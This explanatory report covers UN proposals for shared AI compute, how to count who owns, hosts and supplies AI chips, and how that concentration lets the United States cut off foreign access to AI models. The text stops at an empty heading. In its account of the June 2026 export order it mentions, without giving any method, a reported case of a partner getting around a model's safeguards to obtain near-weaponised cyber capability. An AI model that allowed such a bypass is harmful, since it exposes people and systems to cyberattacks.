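# Control of UN-run data centres and AI computing power, and what concentrated access means for relations between states

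## What the UN has proposed and what does not yet exist

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, buildings that house thousands of specialised chips and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. A few states and firms hold most of those chips. Since 2024 the United Nations (UN) has been discussing how other countries might get more access to computing power, mainly through a fund and a network of national centres. A data centre run by the UN itself would go further than either. Anyone designing such a facility, or assessing a plan for one, would need to ask early on who would decide what it is used for.

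As of December 2026, no UN-run AI data centre exists, and the UN Secretary-General's plans do not include one. The UN has a scientific panel, a yearly conference in its first year, and a network of centres that began in July. A fund has also been proposed, but it has no money.

### Compute, chips and data centres

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the system responds to a user's input. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. The machines run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Both consist largely of simple arithmetic that many small circuits can do at the same time, so AI developers use accelerators, which are chips built for such calculations. The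 best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU.

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or a site's electrical capacity. The most convenient unit for sharing it is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator running for one hour. A facility with 1,000 accelerators has 24,000 accelerator-hours to allocate each day, minus time lost to repairs and idling.

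How much computing power a user needs depends on the task. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, a developer needs a huge number of accelerators for weeks or months, with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Adapting an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published, takes far less. A hospital or ministry can run inference on a modest installation or on rented machines abroad. "Access to compute" can therefore mean a few accelerators at a university or a share of the world's largest installation, and UN officials nearly always mean something close to the former.

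### Six kinds of control

Control over a data centre comes in at least six kinds, and different parties can hold them.

- Owning it. The owner can sell the machines, add to them or close the site.
- Operating it. The operator's engineers hold the administrator accounts. They can stop a job or slow it down, and they will usually be the first to notice that a user has broken the rules.
- Hosting it. The site sits under some state's laws and on its power grid. A host agreement, a treaty between an international body and the state where it sits, can keep the police and the courts out. It cannot generate electricity.
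- Supplying its chips. The manufacturer, and any government whose permission the manufacturer needs to export, decides whether the facility gets its next generation of accelerators.
- Paying for it. Accelerators go out of date within a few years, so the bill comes back. A donor who leaves can shrink the facility without winning a vote.
- Deciding who uses it. Somebody has to choose among the applicants for accelerator-hours and say what they may do with them.

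A big cloud company holds four of these kinds of control in many of its own data centres, since it owns and operates them, pays for them and chooses its customers. A UN facility would probably divide them among several parties. For example, the UN might own the machines while a company operated them under contract and a handful of rich states paid. If the members voted to give computing time to researchers from a country under sanctions, the state that licensed the chips could forbid that use. The company could comply for fear of penalties at home, and the researchers would get nothing, even though the UN owned the machines. Ownership, which the phrase "UN-run" suggests, may therefore be among the weakest kinds of control.

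Customers may hold none of the six. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, someone asked Mia Mottley, Barbados's prime minister, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). At the same event, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, founders who carefully balance governments' votes in a facility, but then sign a routine contract with an operator, leave much of the question of control open.

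### From an expert report to a fund proposal

The UN's proposals go back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the UN AI Advisory Body. The body's members were experts who had worked on it since October 2023 in a personal capacity. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, and a capacity development network that would link UN-affiliated centres and provide expertise, compute and training data through them. In a UN message welcoming the report, Guterres also listed a Global Fund on AI among the recommendations.

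The experts noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. They thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries computing power that even the richest states and companies struggled to acquire. They aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide" and to support models that developers build across several sites. This goal is much more modest than parity, and every later UN document on the subject has kept to it.

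Governments took up part of the package in the same month. The Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted by consensus, addresses how to pay for AI capacity. In it, member states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the experts' recommendation into account, and to submit them to the Assembly for consideration. They did not create a fund. The United Nations page that tracks the Compact's commitments marks the request as completed because the Secretary-General submitted his report.

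He did so in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have weak power and internet connections, few experts and little or no compute. Tier 1 countries have some basic machines in universities or government institutions and are trying out applications in fields such as health and farming. Only tier 4 countries train large models of their own. The gap extends beyond hardware to planning. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all member states.

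According to Guterres, a tier 0 country first needs a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (minimum AI capacity for short), which is a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and some international collaboration. He expects the compute part to be small, and for tiers 0 and 1 he suggests a minimal amount of local capacity supplemented by cloud services. A country with minimum AI capacity could test AI in its public services and adapt existing models, and its officials would have some first-hand experience to draw on when they write rules.

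The Global Fund for AI would pay for this. Guterres puts the initial commitment at $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Contributions would be voluntary and come mostly from governments and philanthropies, though he also lists several less common ways of raising money. He notes that other announcements, including a $60 billion fund that a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up, often had no clear source of money. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements.

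The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small island countries. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million to cover training, data and strategy as well as machines. Guterres has a smaller group in mind for the first round, so the actual grants could be larger, but at best they would pay for a starter installation and the people to run it.

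In February 2026, Guterres settled on the top of the range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that he told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, "Our target is $3 billion," and added that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The comparison fairly shows that the money exists, but it gives no company or state a reason to pay.

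### The Panel, the Dialogue and the network

The experts' other recommendations have made more progress. In February 2026 the UN appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations (2026) describes them as independent of any government, company or institution. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. On 1 July the co-chairs released a preliminary report, which the members had written in about six weeks. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

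The Panel supplies evidence and makes no recommendations, so a proposal for a shared computing facility will not come from the Panel. At the UN launch briefing, Ressa said that the United States alone had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. When reporters then asked what governments should commit to, and whether an international body should examine new models before release, both co-chairs declined to answer. Bengio reasonably explained that policy advice would politicise the work and damage its value as science.

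The UN's forum for proposals is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended, and that the agenda included AI divides and human oversight. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The Dialogue only hosts discussions and has no budget for computing hardware.

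The UN-supported AI network was founded on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, when representatives signed a cooperation framework in the World Trade Organization's building in Geneva. Guterres had invited states in his 2025 report to create centres for exchange and cooperation on AI and offer them to such a network. The fullest account is *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), published by Fudan University, a member institution. It puts the membership at 19 countries and organisations, and names Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and the African Union among the signatories. The United States is not on the list. Guterres said in a speech in Shanghai that more than 20 countries had nominated centres by 17 July, as UN News reported in Global Issues' *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026).

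The network's list of plans begins with courses and training. Members also plan to promote "open computing" and open data infrastructure, but Fudan's account does not give a number of accelerators or promise any computing hours. According to that account, institutions from China, Senegal and India jointly led the preparations, and Fudan's centre led the planning of the interim secretariat and the detailed rules. The university has an incentive to exaggerate its role. But whoever first drafts a network's rules has some influence over who later gets what through it, and few governments seem to be competing for the job at this stage.

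### Where the fund stands

Guterres has been saying for roughly a year that he will soon act on the Global Fund for AI. In a United Nations speech after his July 2025 report, he said he would soon begin consultations on setting it up. On 1 July 2026 he promised proposals on capacity "soon", and in Shanghai on 17 July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. As of early December, there is no public sign of those recommendations or of a pledge from any state. On 23 November, UN News still described the fund as something he "has proposed".

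The Bridgetown summit, on that same day, produced the closest thing yet to a plan for sharing computing hardware. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs. They apparently left open who would own the pools and who would pay for them. The summit's Call to Action urges more investment in the global South but doesn't commit anyone to a specific amount.

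South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub at the General Assembly in September so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that every region should develop its own computing power. Donald Trump told the same Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI drift into global governance (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

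Read narrowly, neither American statement rules out a voluntary fund that pays for training courses and a few racks of chips in poor countries. Such a fund doesn't need US consent, but it needs donors, and the United States, which has by far the most compute, has shown no interest in being one. A data centre run by the UN itself, with rules about who may use it and for what, would look much more like what Trump was rejecting.

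### How far this is from a UN-run data centre

The gap is large, in kind as well as in money. The fund would give the UN and its donors a say over payment, which is one of the six kinds of control, and over which national projects receive grants. Countries would own or rent the machines, and the network leaves each centre under the control of the university or institute that runs it. Guterres lists access to compute "for experimental purposes" among the gifts in kind that companies and states might offer, but the lenders would keep the machines and provide only computing time. He also suggests that the fund could be time-limited, with an exit strategy. That suits a grant programme but not a data centre, which has to replace its accelerators every few years for as long as it stays open.

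A UN-run data centre would need a mandate from member states, a site, an operator, AI chips and a recurring budget. The 2025 report provides for none of these, and in it Guterres writes that the UN "cannot and should not act alone".

The UN already runs data centres for its own purposes. The UN, the UN Development Programme and the World Health Organization founded the International Computing Centre in 1971, after a General Assembly resolution in December 1970, so that UN organisations could share data-processing equipment instead of each buying their own. The Centre, based in Geneva, now provides hosting, cloud services, cybersecurity and software to UN agencies and other international organisations, and covers its costs by charging them. This record is somewhat encouraging for anyone designing a shared UN computing facility, since it shows that UN bodies can operate computers jointly for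 half a century without much trouble.

The centre is only a partial precedent for an AI facility serving poorer countries. The organisations that use the centre also pay for it and sit on the committee that oversees it, so they can object to how it treats them both as members and as customers. Most users of the AI facility would not be paying for it, which would lead to disputes over whether the users or the funders should decide how it is run. The facility would also need a wider mandate, because the centre's founders meant it to serve the UN's own organisations, not researchers or companies in member states.

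### What could change in 2027

The fund is mainly Guterres's proposal, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026. The General Assembly asked him for options and has received them. His successor could publish the missing recommendations, fold the fund into another programme or drop it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of the next Secretary-General critical, partly because the handover falls in the middle of the UN's attempt to govern AI.

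The UN may not have a new secretary-general by January. After ten secret straw polls, the Security Council had still not agreed on a candidate by 4 December, and diplomats were speculating about a caretaker, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a candidate. A caretaker would struggle to raise $3 billion, particularly while American funding cuts are straining the budget of the rest of the organisation. A candidate who needs American approval also has little reason to campaign on a global fund for AI, although the winner could still take it up afterwards.

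The Global Digital Compact is also due for review in 2027. The president of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who will steer the review. Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the UN University, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) that much depends on how broadly they define its scope. He wants it to also cover arrangements outside the UN, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other members founded in Shanghai in July, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate the AI supply chain. Each chooses its own members. Countries with little to trade join on terms they cannot set, and get what he calls "dependency with better access".

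A narrow review would check whether the UN had done what each paragraph of the Compact called for. The paragraph on AI financing called for a report, which now exists, and the tracker already lists this item as "Completed". A narrow review could therefore stop considering the fund before anyone has paid into it.

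## Counting who holds AI computing power

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate who holds them from company announcements, sales figures and customs records. The estimates depend heavily on what "holding" means. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, where the data centres' owners come from, and where the chip suppliers come from. These correspond to hosting, owning and supplying, three of the six kinds of control over a data centre.

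Suppose an American cloud company opens a data centre with 10,000 AI chips in Kenya, a middle-income country. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them in Taiwan.

| What one counts | Whose total the 10,000 accelerators join | What that country's government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the machines | Kenya | Tax, inspect or close the site |
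| Nationality of the owner and operator | United States | Give the company orders about data and customers |
| Nationality of the chip designer | United States | Refuse a licence for replacement chips |
| Place of manufacture | Taiwan | Restrict exports of the next batch |

All four rows are correct. A Kenyan minister announcing new national AI capacity would use the first, and an American official working out how far US law reaches would use the second. But anyone who adds Kenya's total by location to America's total by owner counts the same accelerators twice. The table also doesn't show who gets to use the accelerators. If the company rents 9,500 of them to customers in Europe, Kenyan users can bid for at most 500.

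### Where the machines stand

The 75 per cent that Maria Ressa quoted for the United States counts computing power by where it is located. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives this figure, along with 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for all other countries together, as shares of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. The Panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, which uses data up to March 2025.

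Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for systems that had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the largest system at the time. For each one they multiplied the number of chips by the chip's advertised top speed, then added up the results by country. After they removed planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful entries, 470 systems were left, slightly fewer than the 500 in the description "the 500 largest known". The dataset includes only systems that owners had disclosed and the researchers could find. The researchers estimate that these make up only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that fits their definition.

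They still consider the national shares reliable, mainly because they cross-checked them against other data. Their coverage of China, for instance, seems to be about as good as their coverage of the United States. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the dataset, reported the same shares for May 2025 in an update.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. AI chips can do arithmetic with longer or shorter numbers, and newer chips are much faster with short ones. The 75 and 15 per cent figures are for 16-bit numbers, where the American systems in the sample have about five times the capacity of the Chinese ones. Pilz and colleagues also convert the same systems into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, using the shortest number format that each chip supports. By that measure the United States has 850,000 and China 110,000, a lead of nearly eight to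 one.

A newer count relies on a different kind of evidence. Using customs records and estimates of Chinese chip production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Customs officers record shipments whether or not the buyer ever announces a data centre, so this method avoids the biggest weakness of the earlier one. I would therefore be surprised if

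 the true American share were far from three-quarters. The Chinese share is less certain.

The newer data matter because the stock of chips changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers acquired most of today's AI compute after March 2025, when the data in the Panel's source end.

Few other countries have much AI computing power. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, have marginal shares in Pilz and colleagues' sample.

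Earlier studies counted places instead of chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, surveyed the "cloud regions" of the largest cloud companies, the locations where each company offers its services. They sorted countries into a Compute North, whose public clouds had chips suited to training, a Compute South, whose chips were more useful for inference, and a Compute Desert with no public cloud AI compute at all. A similar pilot census in 2023 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, with 101 of those regions in OECD members. Only 13 OECD countries hosted public cloud compute that could support training.

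The follow-up by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu widened the census to nine providers with about 70 per cent of the market. It found AI data centres in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The old classes still describe a real difference between countries, but a census of regions counts a site with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with 100,000. It also misses the sites that companies build for themselves, which are now too big to leave out. Meta has no cloud business, so its data centres would not appear on a map of public clouds. Neither would Colossus, the site that the AI company xAI had filled with 200,000 chips by March 2025.

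### Who owns and operates them

Counting by owner rather than by country shows how much of the world's AI computing power a few companies hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) takes estimates of how many AI chips each supplier has sold and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

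These are estimates, and the allocation to individual companies is the least certain part. Epoch AI (2026) relies partly on Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue, and on analysts' estimates of how much each bought. But an error in dividing chips between Microsoft and Meta, for example, would not change the combined share of the five companies.

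Cloud companies rent much of their computing power to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips under the cloud companies that own them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added a separate count of who uses computing power. If a UN data centre rented its chips from Microsoft, a count of owners would include them in Microsoft's share, even if the UN controlled all their use.

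Governments and universities own little by comparison. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, the companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The largest known public system, El Capitan at a US government laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus. If anything, the sample overstates the public share, because governments are more open about their machines than companies are.

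*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), examined how much computing power American companies run in other countries, which the figures above don't show. It covered public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. For projects described as having AI uses, the shares were 27 and 56 per cent. Companies from the host country operated 11 per cent of the total by value.

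The 48 per cent is probably too low for this set of projects, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. The American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent, depending on how much of that investment American companies run. Among projects with a known operator, their share was about 75 per cent.

It is less clear whether the projects represent the rest of the world. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured schemes that governments advertise. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and have little on China. They also use investment as a stand-in for computing power, although the same money buys fewer accelerators where land and construction cost more.

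Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach, either because it is on American soil or because an American company operates it. They start from Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is in the United States, and add 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent to account for capacity that American companies operate abroad. The total is 76 per cent, or 80 per cent using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects instead of 48.

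The sum relies on Synergy's figure for very large ("hyperscale") data centres, which do plenty of ordinary computing as well as AI. Its second step also treats China like any other foreign country, although American companies are unlikely to operate half of China's data centres. Using the customs-based shares instead, and leaving China out of the second step, gives 72 per cent plus 56 per cent of 18 per cent, or about 82 per cent. The inputs have different dates and units, so the close match with 80 per cent is partly luck. Still, about four-fifths seems a reasonable working figure for AI compute.

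The wider cloud market, which includes data storage and ordinary software as well as AI, is similarly concentrated. American providers supply 75 per cent of global cloud services, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), and the Panel reports that the three largest providers hold more than 60 per cent of the market. A ministry that keeps its data with one of them may find it easiest to run its AI there too.

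### Who supplies the chips

American dominance is greatest in chip design. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five suppliers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or about 65.5 per cent of the total. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. The four American companies supplied about 97 per cent of the computing power in this comparison.

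The Panel gives Nvidia a larger share, 80 per cent or more of the market for AI chip design. The difference probably comes from Google and Amazon, which make chips largely for their own data centres. A count of chips sold on the open market would leave most of those out. The higher figure is arguably more relevant to a country or UN body that wants to buy accelerators outright.

Other stages of chip supply are just as concentrated as design, but in other countries. According to the United Nations report, Taiwan's TSMC has at least 80 per cent of the market for leading-edge chip production, and the Dutch company ASML has at least 80 per cent of the market for the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies have more than 60 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an accelerator fast enough to keep it busy. The American-designed chips in the Kenyan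 data centre therefore depend on a Taiwanese factory that depends on Dutch machines. The American, Taiwanese or Dutch government could interrupt supply through export controls.

Only China has a serious alternative, and it is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

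Outside the United States, the American share of AI computing power is much higher when counted by supplier than by operator. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American companies operated projects that made up 56 per cent of AI investment, but had some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in projects that made up 93 per cent. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. The founders of a shared facility could choose a neutral host country and hire an operator from a third country, but they would very likely still buy American chips.

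### How much China has

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power run from about 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they differ in what they include. A common total makes them easier to compare. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

The low figure, just over 5 per cent, covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, but not smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the legal stock raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent, and adding the top of the range raises it to about 13 per cent.

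Chinese companies also rent machines in other countries, which US export controls generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these machines and smuggled chips in its estimate of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the world total. The estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and even the upper figure would be only 24 per cent. In the reverse of the Kenyan example, an accelerator in Malaysia that works for a Chinese company counts as Malaysian by location but Chinese by use.

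The Panel's 15 per cent counts the Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues could find on Chinese soil in March 2025, so it measures something different from ChinaTalk's similar-looking figure. Part of the drop to 10 per cent in the customs-based count may be real, since China's share has been falling, and part may come from the unit of measurement. In H100-equivalents, Chinese systems have about 13 per cent of American capacity in the older sample and about 14 per cent in the customs-based count.

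Secrecy also makes these counts less accurate, by an amount nobody can measure well. After the United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese supercomputing centres, Chinese owners had good reason to publish less, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat the Chinese data as a lower bound for this reason. They leave China out of their chart of planned capacity through 2030 because they have too little information. Readers who assume this means China has no planned capacity would badly overestimate the future American lead.

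### Unbuilt projects and small samples

Announced projects can distort a ranking far more than smuggling does. A graphic by Voronoi (2025) credits the United States with 39.6 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million. Together, these figures are over three times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The Emirati figure also cannot be right given its own chip count of about 188,000, because each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s.

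The numbers seem to come from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking based on 746 clusters from Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset. That dataset includes planned systems as well as running ones. Pilz and colleagues removed 113 planned systems before they calculated national shares, but TRG apparently did not. Counting planned systems overstates the computing power of countries that have announced large projects but run few machines. A government could make the same mistake in good faith when it describes what it would contribute to a shared facility.

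More careful work has a milder version of the problem. The $360 billion in the study by Richardson and colleagues includes planned projects, and 12 per cent of all the projects had already run into delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or other setbacks. In Russia the figure was 36 per cent. Chips that have been sold may not be running yet either. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, against 20 million sold, assuming that chips take about three months to go from sale to use. Anyone comparing offers from possible host countries should therefore ask how many accelerators are running on a given date.

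Small samples cause a different kind of error. Pilz and colleagues found 43 per cent of Meta's capacity, 10 per cent of Amazon's, none of Apple's, and less than 4 per cent of the accelerators that Google designs for itself. Because of these gaps, they decline to rank companies. In their data, China's share rises to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 and then falls, but they are unsure whether this really happened.

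A single site can greatly change the share of a place with little compute. The sample contains about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union, and one more site the size of Colossus would have multiplied that by five. National shares are therefore good enough to show that the United States is far ahead, but a poor basis for ranking, say, the tenth country against the twentieth, or for setting votes or fees in a shared facility.

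### What African researchers can use

In May 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, spoke about how concentrated AI has become. GeekWire (2026), reporting on the talk, said that researchers and developers across Africa had fewer than 1,000 GPUs available for training models on local-language data. That would be fewer than 19 for each of the continent's 54 countries if they were divided equally. More than a year before the talk, the Colossus supercomputer already had 200,000 chips.

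GeekWire names no dataset behind the number and does not say which GPUs it covers, so it is best to treat the number as a rough order of magnitude. It is also narrower than the other figures, because it counts what a particular group of people can use for a particular purpose and is little guide to how many chips are in African data centres. The imaginary site in Kenya would add 10,000 accelerators to Africa's total by location, but if local universities could not afford the rental price, their researchers would be no better off.

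This kind of count is probably the most useful one for a shared facility. A thousand accelerators would be too few to notice in any national statistic, but if GeekWire's figure is about right, reserving them for African researchers would more than double what those researchers have now.

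## How control of computing power becomes power over other states

A country that holds most of the world's AI accelerators gains power over other countries only if they depend on those machines and lack a good substitute, and if its government has a legal way to make the owners do what it wants. Farrell and Newman (2019) worked out these conditions for banking and the internet in *Weaponised interdependence*.

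### Hubs that others cannot avoid

The political scientists Farrell and Newman treat the world economy as a set of networks, each made up of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because those are the most useful. Companies also save money by routing traffic through a few central points. Eventually a handful of nodes become hubs that almost everyone uses. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it against other states.

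A government can gain power over other states by reading the information that passes through a hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. A government can also keep someone from using the hub at all, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can do either only if the hub is under its jurisdiction and its own laws and agencies allow it to give the order.

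Their main example is SWIFT, the service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories by 2016. SWIFT is based near Brussels, so the United States needs European help to cut a country off from it.

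The United States could order American internet companies to hand over information without asking any ally. But Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from the internet. It turned out to have a law it could use to cut them off from AI models.

### Cutting off supply: June 2026

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the consumer version, and Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity, was for selected partners.

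Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce needed only one American company to comply, and did not have to negotiate with a foreign government or seize any chips.

The US Commerce Department used existing export controls, which cover technology as well as goods and treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation a new rule requires, and had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), one of the two legal grounds the department cited was a 2018 act that allows interim controls on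 emerging technologies essential to national security. Rozenshtein calls the action the first time the United States enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the model, and American regulators have not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law was insufficient. No court settled the point, because Anthropic complied at once.

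The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow workaround, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version without White House permission. The other is that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

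Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, attributes their short duration to the comparable models that remained available elsewhere.

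The episode proves that Washington can cut off foreign users of an American model overnight. But Washington made no demand of any state, so the episode leaves open whether it can use this power to change another state's policy. The order was aimed at a company and affected foreign hospitals and software firms only incidentally. A deliberate threat against one country would probably work differently, since that country could prepare for it and other governments might help.

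How badly a cut-off hurts depends on what the user gets from abroad.

| What the user depends on | What a foreign government could stop | How soon the user would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's servers | All use of the model | Within hours |
| Rented accelerators | Running jobs and access to stored data | Within hours or days |
| Accelerators it has bought | Replacements, spare parts and some software updates | Over months or years |
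| An open-weight model on its own accelerators | Later versions of the model | When better models appear elsewhere |

What happened in June 2026 is an example of the first row. A shared facility that only resold access to an American model would have stopped working that evening, while one that ran open-weight models on its own machines would have kept running.

### How other countries reacted

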